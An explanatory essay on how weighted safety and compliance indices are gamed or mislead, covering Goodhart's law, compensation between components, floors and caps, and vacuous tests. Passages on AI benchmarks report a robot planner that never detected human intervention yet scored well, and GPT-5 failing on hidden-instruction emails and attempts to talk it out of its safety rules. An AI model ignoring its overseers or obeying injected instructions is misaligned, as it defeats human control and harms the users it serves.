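# How composite governance scores are gamed: weighted indices of safety and compliance that rise while the property they measure does not

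## What a composite governance score is, and what Goodhart's law says about it

A composite governance score, also called an index, is a single number that an organisation computes from several measurements of safety or compliance, usually as a weighted average. A software company might compute one for each release, a health ministry for each hospital, and a buyer for each contractor. The organisation then uses the score in a decision, such as whether to ship the release or pay the contractor.

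The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building indices that compare countries, gives the usual reasons for using one. A single figure condenses a complex subject for decision-makers, is easier for the public to read than a long table of separate indicators, and shows change over time. The handbook also warns that an index may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" and may lead to bad policy if it ignores whatever is hard to measure. It describes, without trying to settle, an ongoing disagreement between "aggregators", who think a summary figure captures something real and gets attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at the list of indicators because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary. A later OECD publication, which presents its own composites, concedes that users often misread composites because they cannot see how the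 builders produced the number.

English hospitals have been rated by composite scores for much of this century. From 2001 the Department of Health published annual "star ratings", which reduced about 50 kinds of targets to one summary score per organisation. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how a poor rating brought public shaming for the organisation and a higher risk of dismissal for its managers. The current scheme, in NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, scores each metric from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), averages the scores, and uses thresholds to turn the average into one of four segments. Whatever its average, an organisation with an underlying financial deficit can do no better than segment 3.

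### The parts of a score, and an invented example

The *property* is what the makers of a score want it to track, such as the actual safety of a software release. Nobody can measure that directly before the release has run for a while, so they measure a *proxy*, something that tends to go with it. Each measured quantity in the formula is a *component*, and its multiplier is its *nominal weight* (nominal because a component's real influence on the score can differ from it). The *pass mark* is the score at which the release, contract or bonus is approved. *Validity* is the degree to which the score tracks the property.

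The following index is an illustration, and no organisation uses it:

I = 0.4C + 0.3R + 0.3S, with a pass mark of 80

Each component runs from 0 to 100. C is test coverage, the percentage of the program's lines that run at least once during its automated tests. R is the percentage of changes to the program for which the company's records show a completed review by a second engineer. S is the score from an automated scan of the program for known security weaknesses, where 100 means the scan found none. A release with C = 70, R = 80 and S = 80 scores 28 + 24 + 24 = 76 and does not ship. Ten more points of coverage would add four points to the index, enough to pass.

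A pass mark changes behaviour by turning a graded score into a yes or no. Releases that score 81 and 97 get the same approval if both are above the mark. Bevan and Hood call this a threshold effect, in which units below the target are under pressure to improve, while units above it have a reason to let their performance fall towards it.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about what happens to a measure under pressure, began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, tells the story in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970, he and his colleagues found that the British public's demand for money followed a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank argued from this that it could steer the money supply through interest rates and drop its direct limits on bank lending. It dropped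 the limits in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relation predicted.

Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of rules, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. This competition went so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, held up. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred definition of money.

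That observation became a footnote in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in 1976, lists it as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In the original wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The banks were competing for business under new rules, not trying to fool the Bank of England, but the old statistics still stopped describing them.

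The version that most people quote came two decades later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the spread of audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, connects this sentence with examination performance. Strathern's wording is broader than Goodhart's footnote, which described a tendency in a statistical relation, because it covers any measure. It is also more absolute, because it leaves no room for measures that get somewhat worse but stay useful, as many real scores probably do.

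Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had made a similar point slightly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted as Campbell 2011) at a conference in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it monitors.

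Campbell's police example illustrates both claims. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once solved, which corrupts the number. They could also raise it in a way that corrupts the justice system, by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, according to the sociologist Campbell cites, many the burglar had not committed. In terms of the invented index, the first claim is that R stops showing whether engineers review changes carefully, and the second is that reviewing gets worse because R counts. Campbell took the evidence seriously, though he called it "predominantly anecdotal".

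This limits what a pilot can show. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching but lose that value once scores became the goal. A chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) credits Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that evidence of validity gathered when little depends on a test cannot justify its use for accountability. Similarly, a company might compute its index for a year with nothing depending on the score and find that high-scoring releases fail less often. It would then know something about how well the index measures risk under those conditions, but much less about how well it would do so once bonuses depended on it.

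### Four mechanisms behind the law

Goodhart did not explain in his footnote why the relation should collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, starting from a set-up that closely matches a pass mark. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so it permits every state of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. Here G is the safety of a release, M is the index I, and c is 80.

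The *regressional* variant can occur without misconduct or any change in the world. If M equals G plus random error, selecting for high M also selects for high error. For example, some releases score above 80 because the scanner happened to miss a weakness that week.

The size of the effect is easy to compute in a simple case. Suppose that one could express safety on the same scale as I, that it varied normally across releases with mean μ, and that the error were normal, independent of safety and zero on average. Then:

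expected G, given I = μ + k(I − μ), where k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

If the mean is 70 and the standard deviations are 8 for safety and 6 for the error, k is 64/100, or 0.64. A release that scores 80 then has an expected safety of 76.4, and one that scores 95 has an expected safety of 86. The higher score still indicates the safer release, but the shortfall grows from 3.6 points to 9. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls this effect seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since one can "just use Bayes", which here means discounting high scores by the formula above. The two positions are compatible because the discount corrects the expectation but does not show which high scorer was lucky, and applying it requires knowing k.

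In the *extremal* variant, pressure pushes the metric into a range where the old relation no longer holds. For example, the company saw that coverage went with safety in releases with C between 40 and 75. Teams now push C to 98 by testing trivial code, and in that range more coverage adds almost no safety. Demski and Garrabrant consider this variant harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the pressure grows.

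The *causal* variant arises when the regulator intervenes on the metric and the intervention breaks its link with the goal. For example, suppose careful teams both complete their reviews and write safe code. If the company then makes its software refuse any change without a recorded review, R rises to 100 in careless teams without making them more careful. Goodhart's own case seems closest to this variant, since the authorities relied on a relation that depended on the old rules when they changed those rules.

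The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with goals of its own. For example, a contractor who is paid if the score reaches 80 might set the scanner to skip the folder that contains the known weaknesses. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category. They also note that an adversary can exploit any of the other mechanisms, for instance by submitting ten nearly identical releases and keeping the one that happens to scan best.

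In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not too rare, the strong form becomes likely. Their result describes the limit as optimisation continues, which an index capped at 100 never reaches. It therefore applies to I only as a warning that how badly wrong the score can occasionally be matters more than how wrong it is on average.

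*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) represents the same distinction geometrically, with the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle. The cosine of that angle measures how much the goal gains from work aimed purely at the proxy. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so a team that cares only about the proxy still does some good. At 90 degrees its work does no good, and beyond 90 it does harm. In Braganza's simulations of competing agents, corruption settles at a level that depends on this angle and on how much people want to do the job well for its own sake, and that level need not be ruinous.

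### The ways a score can rise

The four mechanisms explain why a score stops tracking the property it measures. Someone looking at a score that has just gone up first needs to find out what people did to raise it. The release that scored 76, for example, needs four more points.

| How the score rises | What the team does | C | R | S | I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | | 70 | 80 | 80 | 76.0 |
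| Real improvement | Writes tests that check untested payment code, and fixes the faults they find | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |
| Shifting effort between components | Moves engineers from security repairs to writing tests | 88 | 80 | 70 | 80.2 |
| Cosmetic compliance | Approves the outstanding changes without reading them | 70 | 94 | 80 | 80.2 |
| False reporting | Enters 94 for a scan that returned 80 | 70 | 80 | 94 | 80.2 |

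*Gaming* means raising the score by actions that do not improve the property. Cosmetic compliance is gaming in which the measured act takes place but lacks the substance it stands for. For example, a second engineer opened each change and pressed "approve" without reviewing it. False reporting means entering a value that the scored party or the maker of the index knows, or should know, to be untrue. Shifting effort is harder to classify. If ten points of security are worth less than eighteen points of coverage, the team did what the formula rewards and the release is safer. Otherwise, a high value on one component has made up for a more important loss on another (*compensation*, which any weighted average permits), though the team may have acted in good faith.

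A director who sees only the last column cannot distinguish these cases, and the honest team has the lowest passing score. Bevan and Hood make the same point about star ratings. When a hospital reports that it met its targets, four things may have happened: all is well; measured work improved at the expense of unmeasured work; staff met the target in a way that defeated its purpose; or staff missed the target and used the data to hide it. Their example of the third is a rule that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours. In many areas, patients could then not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

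Research on school testing makes a similar division. World Bank-hosted slides on test scores attribute inflated results to reallocation (teaching the emphasised content and neglecting the rest), coaching (drilling the test's format and incidental features) and cheating. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies test preparation by its likely effect on what a gain means. Coaching is not quite the same as an unread review, since a coached pupil does answer the questions. Still, the order is the same in schools, hospitals and software, from real but misdirected work to numbers that reflect no work.

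### When nobody games anything

A score can also fail while everyone behaves well, because the index leaves out something that matters. Suppose a team honestly earns C = 90, R = 95 and S = 92, for an index of 92.1. An auditor could check every test, review and scan behind that score and find each one sound. Then a storage fault destroys the customer records, and the company discovers that its backups do not restore. The index included no measure of backups.

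Bevan and Hood call the assumption behind targets synecdoche, taking a part for the whole. They borrow a distinction between indicators that work as "dials", which give a reliable reading, and those that work as "tin openers", which only show where to start asking questions. Most indicators are tin openers. Other aspects of performance have no usable data, and still others are ones that the people in charge have decided to rank lower. Managing by targets assumes that these omissions do not matter, which Bevan and Hood point out is a large assumption even without gaming. Gaming makes the problem worse, because people who know what the index omits know where they can save effort.

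The remedy is also different, because better evidence for C, R and S would not have protected the customer records. Someone needed to ask what else could go wrong with the release, and nothing in the score of 92.1 showed that this was necessary.

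## How a weighted average lets strong components hide a weak one

A weighted average adds strong and weak results together, so a release with poor security can pass because its test coverage is good. This can happen without anyone entering a false number or approving a change without reading it. How much a strong result can offset a weak one depends on how the index's makers put the measurements on a common scale, weight them and add them up.

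### From raw measurements to a sum

Raw measurements come in different units, such as percentages, hours and counts of faults. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe the most common way of making them comparable, min-max normalisation. On a scale of 0 to 100, the formula is:

x = 100 × (X − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest and highest values used to rescale a component affect how much it counts. The invented index uses raw test coverage, so one more percentage point of coverage adds 0.4 points. Suppose the company instead rescaled coverage so that the lowest value among its past releases, 40%, became 0 and the highest, 90%, became 100. A release with 70% coverage would then have C = 60, and one more percentage point would add 0.8 points to the index, twice as much as before, even though the weight is still 0.4.

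Standardisation, the main alternative, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. This gives every component the same spread, but the average and standard deviation can change from year to year, which makes scores harder to compare over time.

Other conversions can make a component barely respond to what it measures. In *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment*, Paul and Alsmadi (2026) combine six security tools into one score for a Linux server. One tool counts the files that have changed since a reference snapshot. An earlier version of the index subtracted five points per changed file, so twenty changes brought the component to zero. This was too harsh, because making a server more secure also changes files. The new version subtracts ten times the base-10 logarithm of the count. A server with 317 changed files now gets 75,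 and it would take a million changes to bring the component down to 40, so in practice a server keeps most of the component's points however many files change.

Once the components share a scale, the index multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. The ratio of two weights therefore determines how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in the other. In the invented index, a one-point drop in S lowers the index by 0.3 points, and a 0.75-point rise in C restores them.

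Whether a strong component should offset a weak one depends on what each protects against. Tests and reviews both catch ordinary programming errors, so more testing can partly make up for thin reviewing. But neither is likely to catch a known weakness in a third-party library, which is what the security scan is for. The formula still lets a higher testing score offset a lower score for either reviews or the security scan, at a fixed rate that is the same whether the security score S is 90 or 35.

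### The lowest component that can still pass

To find how low one component can go, put all the others at 100. Call the pass mark T and the weight of component j w_j, with all the weights adding up to 1. The release passes if:

100(1 − w_j) + w_j × x_j ≥ T

Solving for x_j gives the lowest value that can pass:

x_j = (T − 100(1 − w_j)) / w_j

For S in the invented index, this is (80 − 70) / 0.3, or 33.3. It is also 33.3 for R, and 50 for C. If the formula gives zero or less, a release can pass even when the component scores zero. With a pass mark of 80, this applies to any component with a weight of 0.2 or less. If an index has ten equally weighted components, a release can pass with two of them at zero, provided the other eight score 100.

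An index with many components hides a weak one more easily than an index with few, because each added component reduces the weight left for the others. Adding a component for every important risk therefore makes the score less sensitive to a failure in any one of them, even though the index looks more thorough.

Paul and Alsmadi tested a server with default settings, no firewall and four confirmed vulnerabilities. It scored 0 on the vulnerability scan but 58.3 on the composite. The scan has a weight of 0.15, so scoring 0 instead of 100 lowers the composite by only 15 points. More than two-fifths of the 58.3 came from the two tools that check for changed files. Paul and Alsmadi had taken the reference snapshots before making any security improvements, so the server got most of those points because it had changed little from its insecure starting state.

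In a separate case study, a basic web server scored 0 on the vulnerability scan both before and after a round of security work, while its composite rose from 49.4 to 53.5. The server did meet more of the configuration rules after the work, but someone who saw only the composite would not know that its scan score was still the worst possible. Paul and Alsmadi describe the composite as a comparative measure, not a definitive one.

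### The cheapest route to a pass

The limit of 33.3 describes an extreme case, in which everything else is perfect. Most teams have a deadline and want to know which work will get them to 80 soonest. Suppose a team starts at 60 on all three components, for an index of 60, and faces these costs:

| Component | Weight | Hours per point | Index points per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R (reviews) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
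| C (coverage) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| S (security scan) | 0.3 | 5 | 0.06 |

The last column is the weight divided by the hours required. The plan that takes the fewest hours is to work down this column, finishing each component before starting the next. Raising R from 60 to 100 takes 8 hours and adds 12 index points. The team gets the other 8 points it needs by raising C from 60 to 80, which takes 20 hours. After 28 hours, the release has C = 80, R = 100 and S = 60, and scores exactly 80.

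No other plan takes fewer hours for the same score, because moving an hour from a higher row to a lower one always loses index points. Bringing all three components to 80 would also give that score but take 124 hours, 100 of them on security.

Raising the pass mark a little does not help either. With R and C both at 100 and S still at 60, the index is 88, so any pass mark up to 88 gives the team no reason to work on security. At a pass mark of 90, the last two index points would take 33 hours of security work, more than the entire original plan.

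Twenty more hours on coverage would raise C from 80 to 100 and add 8 index points. The team could then let S fall from 60 to 33.3 and still pass. Reversing that fall would take 133 hours, at 5 hours a point.

This can happen without bad faith, and doing the easy work first is often right. When Paul and Alsmadi hardened their default server in stages, the composite rose by 9.8 points, 7.05 of them from the vulnerability scan. They attribute this gain mainly to switching on a firewall. That step made the server safer, and all four confirmed vulnerabilities disappeared from the scan. The remaining known flaws needed software upgrades instead of changes to settings, and the scan score stayed at 47 through the rest of the hardening while other components kept rising.

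The times in the example are invented, but their order seems realistic. Getting a second engineer to approve a change takes minutes, while rewriting insecure code can take days. The components that take the least time to raise may also be the easiest to raise without substance, for example with tests that run code and check nothing. The company could change which work raises the score fastest by giving S more weight, but if R's weight stayed at 0.3, S would need a weight above 0.58 before an hour of security work raised the score more than an hour of test writing.

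### Nominal weight and real influence

A manager who reads "security: 30%" will probably assume that security accounts for about 30% of the difference between a high score and a low one. Paruolo and colleagues show that this is usually wrong. Their measure of influence is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a component fixed. When the components are uncorrelated, this share is:

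influence of j = w_j² × variance of j / sum of the same product over all components

Suppose the standard deviation across the company's releases is 15 points for C, 10 for R and 2 for S. C then has 79% of the influence, R has 20% and S has 1%. Reviews (R) and security (S) have the same nominal weight, but reviews have 25 times the influence because the security scores hardly differ from release to release.

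Correlation between components can also give them unequal influence on an index, even when their weights are equal. In one of Paruolo and colleagues' examples, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, which all have the same spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, teaching alone accounts for 66% of the variation in the index and publications for 23%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because they overlap when components are correlated.

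In published indices, too, a component's weight can differ from its influence on the score. The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index gave its four components weights from 11% to 33%, but their influences were nearly the same, between 78% and 84%, because countries that did well on one tended to do well on all. In a 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 0.20 but only a 0.09 share of the total influence.

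Adjusting the weights does not always solve this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component its advertised importance in five indices. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, so countries or universities would lose points for doing well on that component.

Influence and compensation are separate problems, however. A component's influence depends on the scores of existing releases, while the formula fixes the exchange rate between components. If every release currently scores about 90 on security, S has almost no influence on the ranking, but a team that let S fall to 40 would still lose 15 index points and could still recover them elsewhere. Low influence matters mainly because it can mislead people who rely on the index into believing that security strongly affects which releases pass, when so far it has had almost no effect.

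The component with the largest weight in an index can have no visible effect on the scores. The Dependency Confidence Index, presented in *DCI* (Albrecht and Reitmann, 2026), rates open-source software packages on nine factors, and security has the largest weight, 0.277. Across 85 popular Python packages, the correlation between security and the final score was 0.033. Albrecht and Reitmann report that every package received the maximum on both security measurements, but the data must contain some small variation, because a constant has no defined correlation. Dependency management, with a weight of 0.096, had a correlation of 0.76, largely because it could only be 0 or 1. The packages were all well kept, so the result does not show that the security measurements would miss a bad one.

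### Disagreement about the weights

Albrecht and Reitmann took their weights from a survey of ten software developers. Each developer compared the factors two at a time, judging which mattered more and by how much, and a standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, turned the answers into weights. The developers disagreed widely:

| Factor | Lowest individual weight | Highest individual weight | Group weight |
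| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 0.039 | 0.432 | 0.277 |
| Documentation | 0.022 | 0.384 | 0.092 |
| Licence declaration | 0.017 | 0.310 | 0.072 |

These differences in weight greatly affect how far other scores can make up for poor security. If the pass mark is 80 out of 100 and everything else is perfect, a package needs a security score of at least 53.7 under the weights of the developer who cared most about security. Under the weights of the developer who cared least, a package with a security score of zero could get 96 overall. The group weight sets the minimum security score at 27.8, a figure that none of the ten developers chose.

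Some of the disagreement may be noise. The method produces a consistency ratio, which measures how much a person's comparisons contradict one another. As a rule of thumb, comparisons with a ratio above 0.10 are too inconsistent to rely on, and seven of the ten developers had ratios above that. Albrecht and Reitmann call their weights provisional and note that they have not tested whether different weights would change the rankings.

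Many index makers respond to this difficulty by using equal weights. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, do so in a benchmark for robots and similar systems, which tests whether people can keep a system under control as well as whether it completes its tasks. The composite, GovScore, runs from 0 to 1:

GovScore = α × capability + β × recovery + γ × evolution + δ × accountability

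Capability here means using only the functions the robot has permission to use. Recovery covers how it handles failures, evolution covers software upgrades, and accountability covers human intervention and record-keeping. Each of the four families is a weighted average of several metrics, with 18 weights in all, and α, β, γ and δ bring the total to 22 parameters. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated any of them against data. By default, each family gets a weight of 0.25, and the metrics within a family are weighted equally.

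Equal weights avoid an argument over which component matters most, but choosing them is still a decision about how much a strong component can make up for a weak one. One of the four systems in the experiment was a planner modelled on SayCan, in which a language model proposes actions and a second function estimates whether the robot can carry them out. In 25 simulated scenarios, a human supervisor stepped in to stop or redirect the task, and the planner never detected the intervention. Its GovScore was still 0.72, helped by scores of 1.00 for recovery and 0.87 for capability. The results also list its delay in responding to human intervention as zero, the best possible value, presumably because a system that never responds has no delay to record.

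Qin and colleagues recomputed GovScore under three sets of family weights, and the four systems ranked in the same order each time. They kept the 18 weights inside the families equal throughout, so they did not test whether the ranking depends on those weights. A stable ranking also does not establish that 0.72 is an acceptable score for a robot that ignores its supervisor. One of the alternative sets raised the planner's score to 0.79.

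The recovery family also did little to separate the four systems, despite its weight. All of them scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on it, so it added about 0.25 to every GovScore.

### Geometric means, minimums, floors and caps

Index makers can limit compensation by changing how they combine the components. The weighted geometric mean multiplies where the ordinary average adds:

G = C^0.4 × R^0.3 × S^0.3

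A proportional fall in one component now needs a proportional rise in another to offset it, so each further point lost from a weak component lowers the score by more than the last. The release that took the easiest route, with components of 80, 100 and 60, scores 78.5 and fails. The extreme case of 100, 100 and 33.3 scores 71.9.

This helps, but less than it first appears to. The lowest value of component j at which the composite can pass becomes 100 × (T/100)^(1/w_j), which is 47.5 for S instead of 33.3. The quickest plan for the team from the earlier example is now to raise R to 100 as before and C to 84 instead of 80. This takes 32 hours instead of 28 and leaves security at 60.

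The geometric mean also does little to expose a weak component when there are many components. With a weight of 0.08, a component can fall to about 6 out of 100 before the overall score of a release with perfect results elsewhere drops below 80. A zero makes the whole score zero unless the index makers adjust the calculation. The auditors of one index discussed below added 50 to every score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterwards, so that zeros would not dominate.

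Multiplying scores at the top level also doesn't help if a weak result has already been averaged with stronger ones at a lower level. The geometric mean of the SayCan-style planner's four family scores is 0.69, only slightly below its GovScore of 0.72. Its lowest family score, accountability, is still 0.50 because that family combines the planner's failure to detect human intervention with other measurements on which it did better.

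If the index is the minimum of C, R and S, a high component cannot compensate for a low one, and the team has to bring all three to 80, which takes 124 hours. However, differences above the minimum do not affect the score, so a release with components of 80, 80 and 80 scores the same as one with 100, 100 and 80. The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If each of three sound components has an independent 10% chance of a false reading below 80, a sound release fails 27% of the time. With ten components, it fails 65% of the time. Using the minimum also makes sense only if a score of 60 on the security scan is about as bad as 60% coverage, which normalisation alone does not ensure.

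A floor keeps the average but adds a separate condition, for example that S must be at least 70. A cap limits the whole score when a critical component fails, for example to 60 if S is below 50. For a yes-or-no decision, a cap below the pass mark has the same effect as a floor. But with a cap, the failure remains visible in the score even if people later quote it without the conditions.

The table compares the five rules on the same numbers. The last two columns give the cheapest plan for the team that starts at 60 on every component.

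| Rule | Score for (80, 100, 60) | Score for (100, 100, 33.3) | Lowest S that can pass | Hours to pass | S at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 80.0 | 80.0 | 33.3 | 28 | 60 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 78.5 | 71.9 | 47.5 | 32 | 60 |
| Minimum | 60.0 | 33.3 | 80 | 124 | 80 |
| Average, with a floor of 70 on S | 80.0, but fails | 80.0, but fails | 70 | 70.5 | 70 |
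| Average, capped at 60 if S is below 50 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 50 | 28 | 60 |

Apart from the minimum, the floor is the only rule that makes this team do any security work. But it still allows compensation. The ten extra points of S also raise the average, so the team can stop at C = 72.5 instead of 80.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines several of these devices in an index of whether an AI agent is ready for release. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the tool that computes the index. The index is a geometric mean of four scores, for behaviour, context, compliance and governance. Listed serious failures, including prohibited uses and missing mandatory evidence, cap it just below the threshold for a positive verdict. Bousetouane says the geometric mean limits compensation without eliminating it, and relies on the cap for critical failures. The figures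 above support using the mean and the cap in this way.

### Are the caps and penalties large enough?

A cap or penalty stops strong components from offsetting a weak one only if it applies to every serious failure and isn't undone by later averaging. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), written for an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, scores AI agents on ten components. Security has a weight of 0.08, so on weights alone an agent with a security score of zero could still get 92. The paper therefore caps the composite at 30 if security, tool faithfulness (whether the agent reports its tools' results accurately) or execution integrity (whether it follows the expected steps) is 29.9 or lower.

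On a single task, a cap of 30 is low enough for almost any purpose, but the threshold that triggers it is less convincing. An agent that scores 29.9 on security and 100 on everything else gets 30 overall, but one that scores 30 on security gets 94.4. An agent with 30 on all three critical components and 100 on the other seven would get 84.6. Those seven have no cap, even though they include instruction integrity, where a score near zero means that an attacker's instructions replaced the user's.

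Averaging over tasks also brings back compensation, because high scores on some tasks offset low scores on others. Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks each. GPT-5 scored 30, the value of the cap, on two of them, an email containing hidden instructions and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. It scored between 90 and 99 on the other seven, which brought its overall mean to 80.6, so a company with a pass mark of 80 would approve it.

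The level of the cap does affect the mean, which would have been 91.4 if the cap had been 79, just below that pass mark. But even a cap of 30 is not low enough to make two failures in nine visible in the mean. Applying the cap again to the overall score would be more reliable, because a critical failure on any task would then block approval. That might be too strict for these data, since each model attempted each task only once and a single language model, itself one of the five under test, judged every run.

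Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, use a percentage penalty instead. They rate 135 countries on AI policy (60% of the score), the involvement of civil society (10%) and general conditions such as the rule of law (30%). They then reduce the score of any country whose government has deployed AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy:

| Documented deployments | Multiplier | A raw score of 60 becomes |
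| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 54.6 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 54.0 |

The penalty affects 35 countries. In the main text, Adeleke and colleagues write that it ensures "governance failures are not offset by stronger performance elsewhere". The technical annex says "not fully offset", which is more accurate. A country with a raw score of 60 and one documented deployment can get back to 60 by gaining about 4 points on AI policy. With four deployments, it needs about 11. Each further deployment adds a smaller penalty than the last, and the fifth adds none, although no country in the data has more than four.

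So the penalty is too small to stop strong components from offsetting violations, and a country with the maximum number of violations could still score 90. There are reasonable arguments for keeping it small, though. The index relies on public evidence, and Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that countries differ in how much they publish. A severe penalty could fall hardest on governments that are open about what they deploy. The index is also used to rank countries, not to approve anything, so no approval depends on reaching a particular score.

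The same document contains a defence of letting strong scores offset weak ones. A statistical review of the index tested dozens of other ways to compute it and found that geometric averaging changed the rankings more than almost any other, partly because many countries had zeros in areas where AI policy is only beginning. The review concludes that ordinary averages are useful at this stage because they give credit for partial progress. That seems right for a ranking meant to encourage improvement, but it is a much weaker argument for an index used to decide whether to release a product.

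### Crowding just above the floor

The main objection to floors is that people treat them as targets. Each floor is a threshold that pulls higher scores down toward it, the same effect Bevan and Hood describe in English hospitals. A company that sets a floor of 70 on security may soon find that most of its releases score 71.

Some of the crowding may not reflect real performance. English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show that recorded response times in some services spiked at eight minutes, which suggests that staff recorded some slightly slower responses as on time.

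One reply is that a weighted average with a pass mark already gives people a reason to stop early. Under the plain average, a team with S = 85 can let security fall to 33.3 if its other components are perfect. A floor of 70 limits how far it can fall. The remaining objection is psychological, because engineers who used to aim for 85 may well take the floor to mean that 70 is good enough. The company could reduce this risk by continuing to reward higher scores through the average.

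A second reply is that results clustered just above a floor can still be much better than earlier results. Bevan and Hood report that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in 2004, after the government set a four-hour target. Part of this improvement may have come from gaming, and they stress that nobody had audited the figures well enough to say how much. If even half of it was real, many patients had shorter waits, and it matters less that some of them left shortly before the four hours were up.

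Where to put the floor depends partly on how many releases score near it. Suppose that 70 is the lowest acceptable level of security, and that the scan has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company knows nothing else about a release that scores 71, there is a 37% chance that its true level is below 70. This hardly matters when few releases score near the floor, but when most do, the company will regularly approve releases whose true level is below 70. To be 95% confident that each release it approves is at or above 70, it would need a floor of about 75.

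Floors also change which kind of gaming helps a team. Under the plain average, a team four points short on security can compensate with three points of coverage, which takes 3 hours. With a floor, only the security score counts, and raising it four points through repairs takes 20 hours. A team without 20 hours to spare then has more reason to leave a folder out of the scan or change the reported result.

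## How test coverage rises without better testing

Test coverage has the largest weight in the invented index, and a team can raise it with tests that check nothing. A coverage tool records which parts of a program run during its tests, but not whether the tests would fail if the program gave a wrong answer.

The index uses *line coverage*, which counts lines. *Branch coverage* is the percentage of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur at least once, with two outcomes for each `if`. The following function charges a delivery fee of 5, or nothing for orders of 100 or more, and has one test:

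```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    if order >= 100:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_delivery_fee():
    delivery_fee(150)
    delivery_fee(50)
```

The first call takes one branch and the second takes the other, so the test reaches 100% line and branch coverage. However, it contains no *assertion*, a statement that compares a result with the expected value and fails the test if they differ. If someone changed the fee from 5 to 500, the test would still pass, because it can only catch a crash.

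*Mutation testing* measures how well tests detect faults, which coverage does not measure. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a reversed comparison, and runs the tests on each copy. Each changed copy is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* it if at least one test fails. The *mutation score* is the percentage of mutants killed.

The table below shows the results of running three versions of the test against five mutants. Version A is the one above. Version B asserts that the fee is 0 for an order of 150 and 5 for an order of 50. Version C also asserts that the fee is 0 for an order of exactly 100.

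| Change to the function | Version A | Version B | Version C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `>=` becomes `<` | survives | killed | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | survives | killed | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | survives | killed | killed |
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | survives | killed |
| `100` becomes `101` | survives | survives | killed |
| **Line and branch coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
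| **Mutation score** | 0% | 60% | 100% |

A *vacuous test* still passes if someone replaces the code it tests with code that does nothing. Version A is vacuous, but a test with an assertion can be vacuous too. For example, a test that only checks that the fee for an order of 150 is 0 would pass if the whole function were just `return 0`.

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites earlier work by Schuler and Zeller on a parser from a real project whose tests ran 83% of its statements without checking any of the parsed results.

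### How well coverage predicts fault detection

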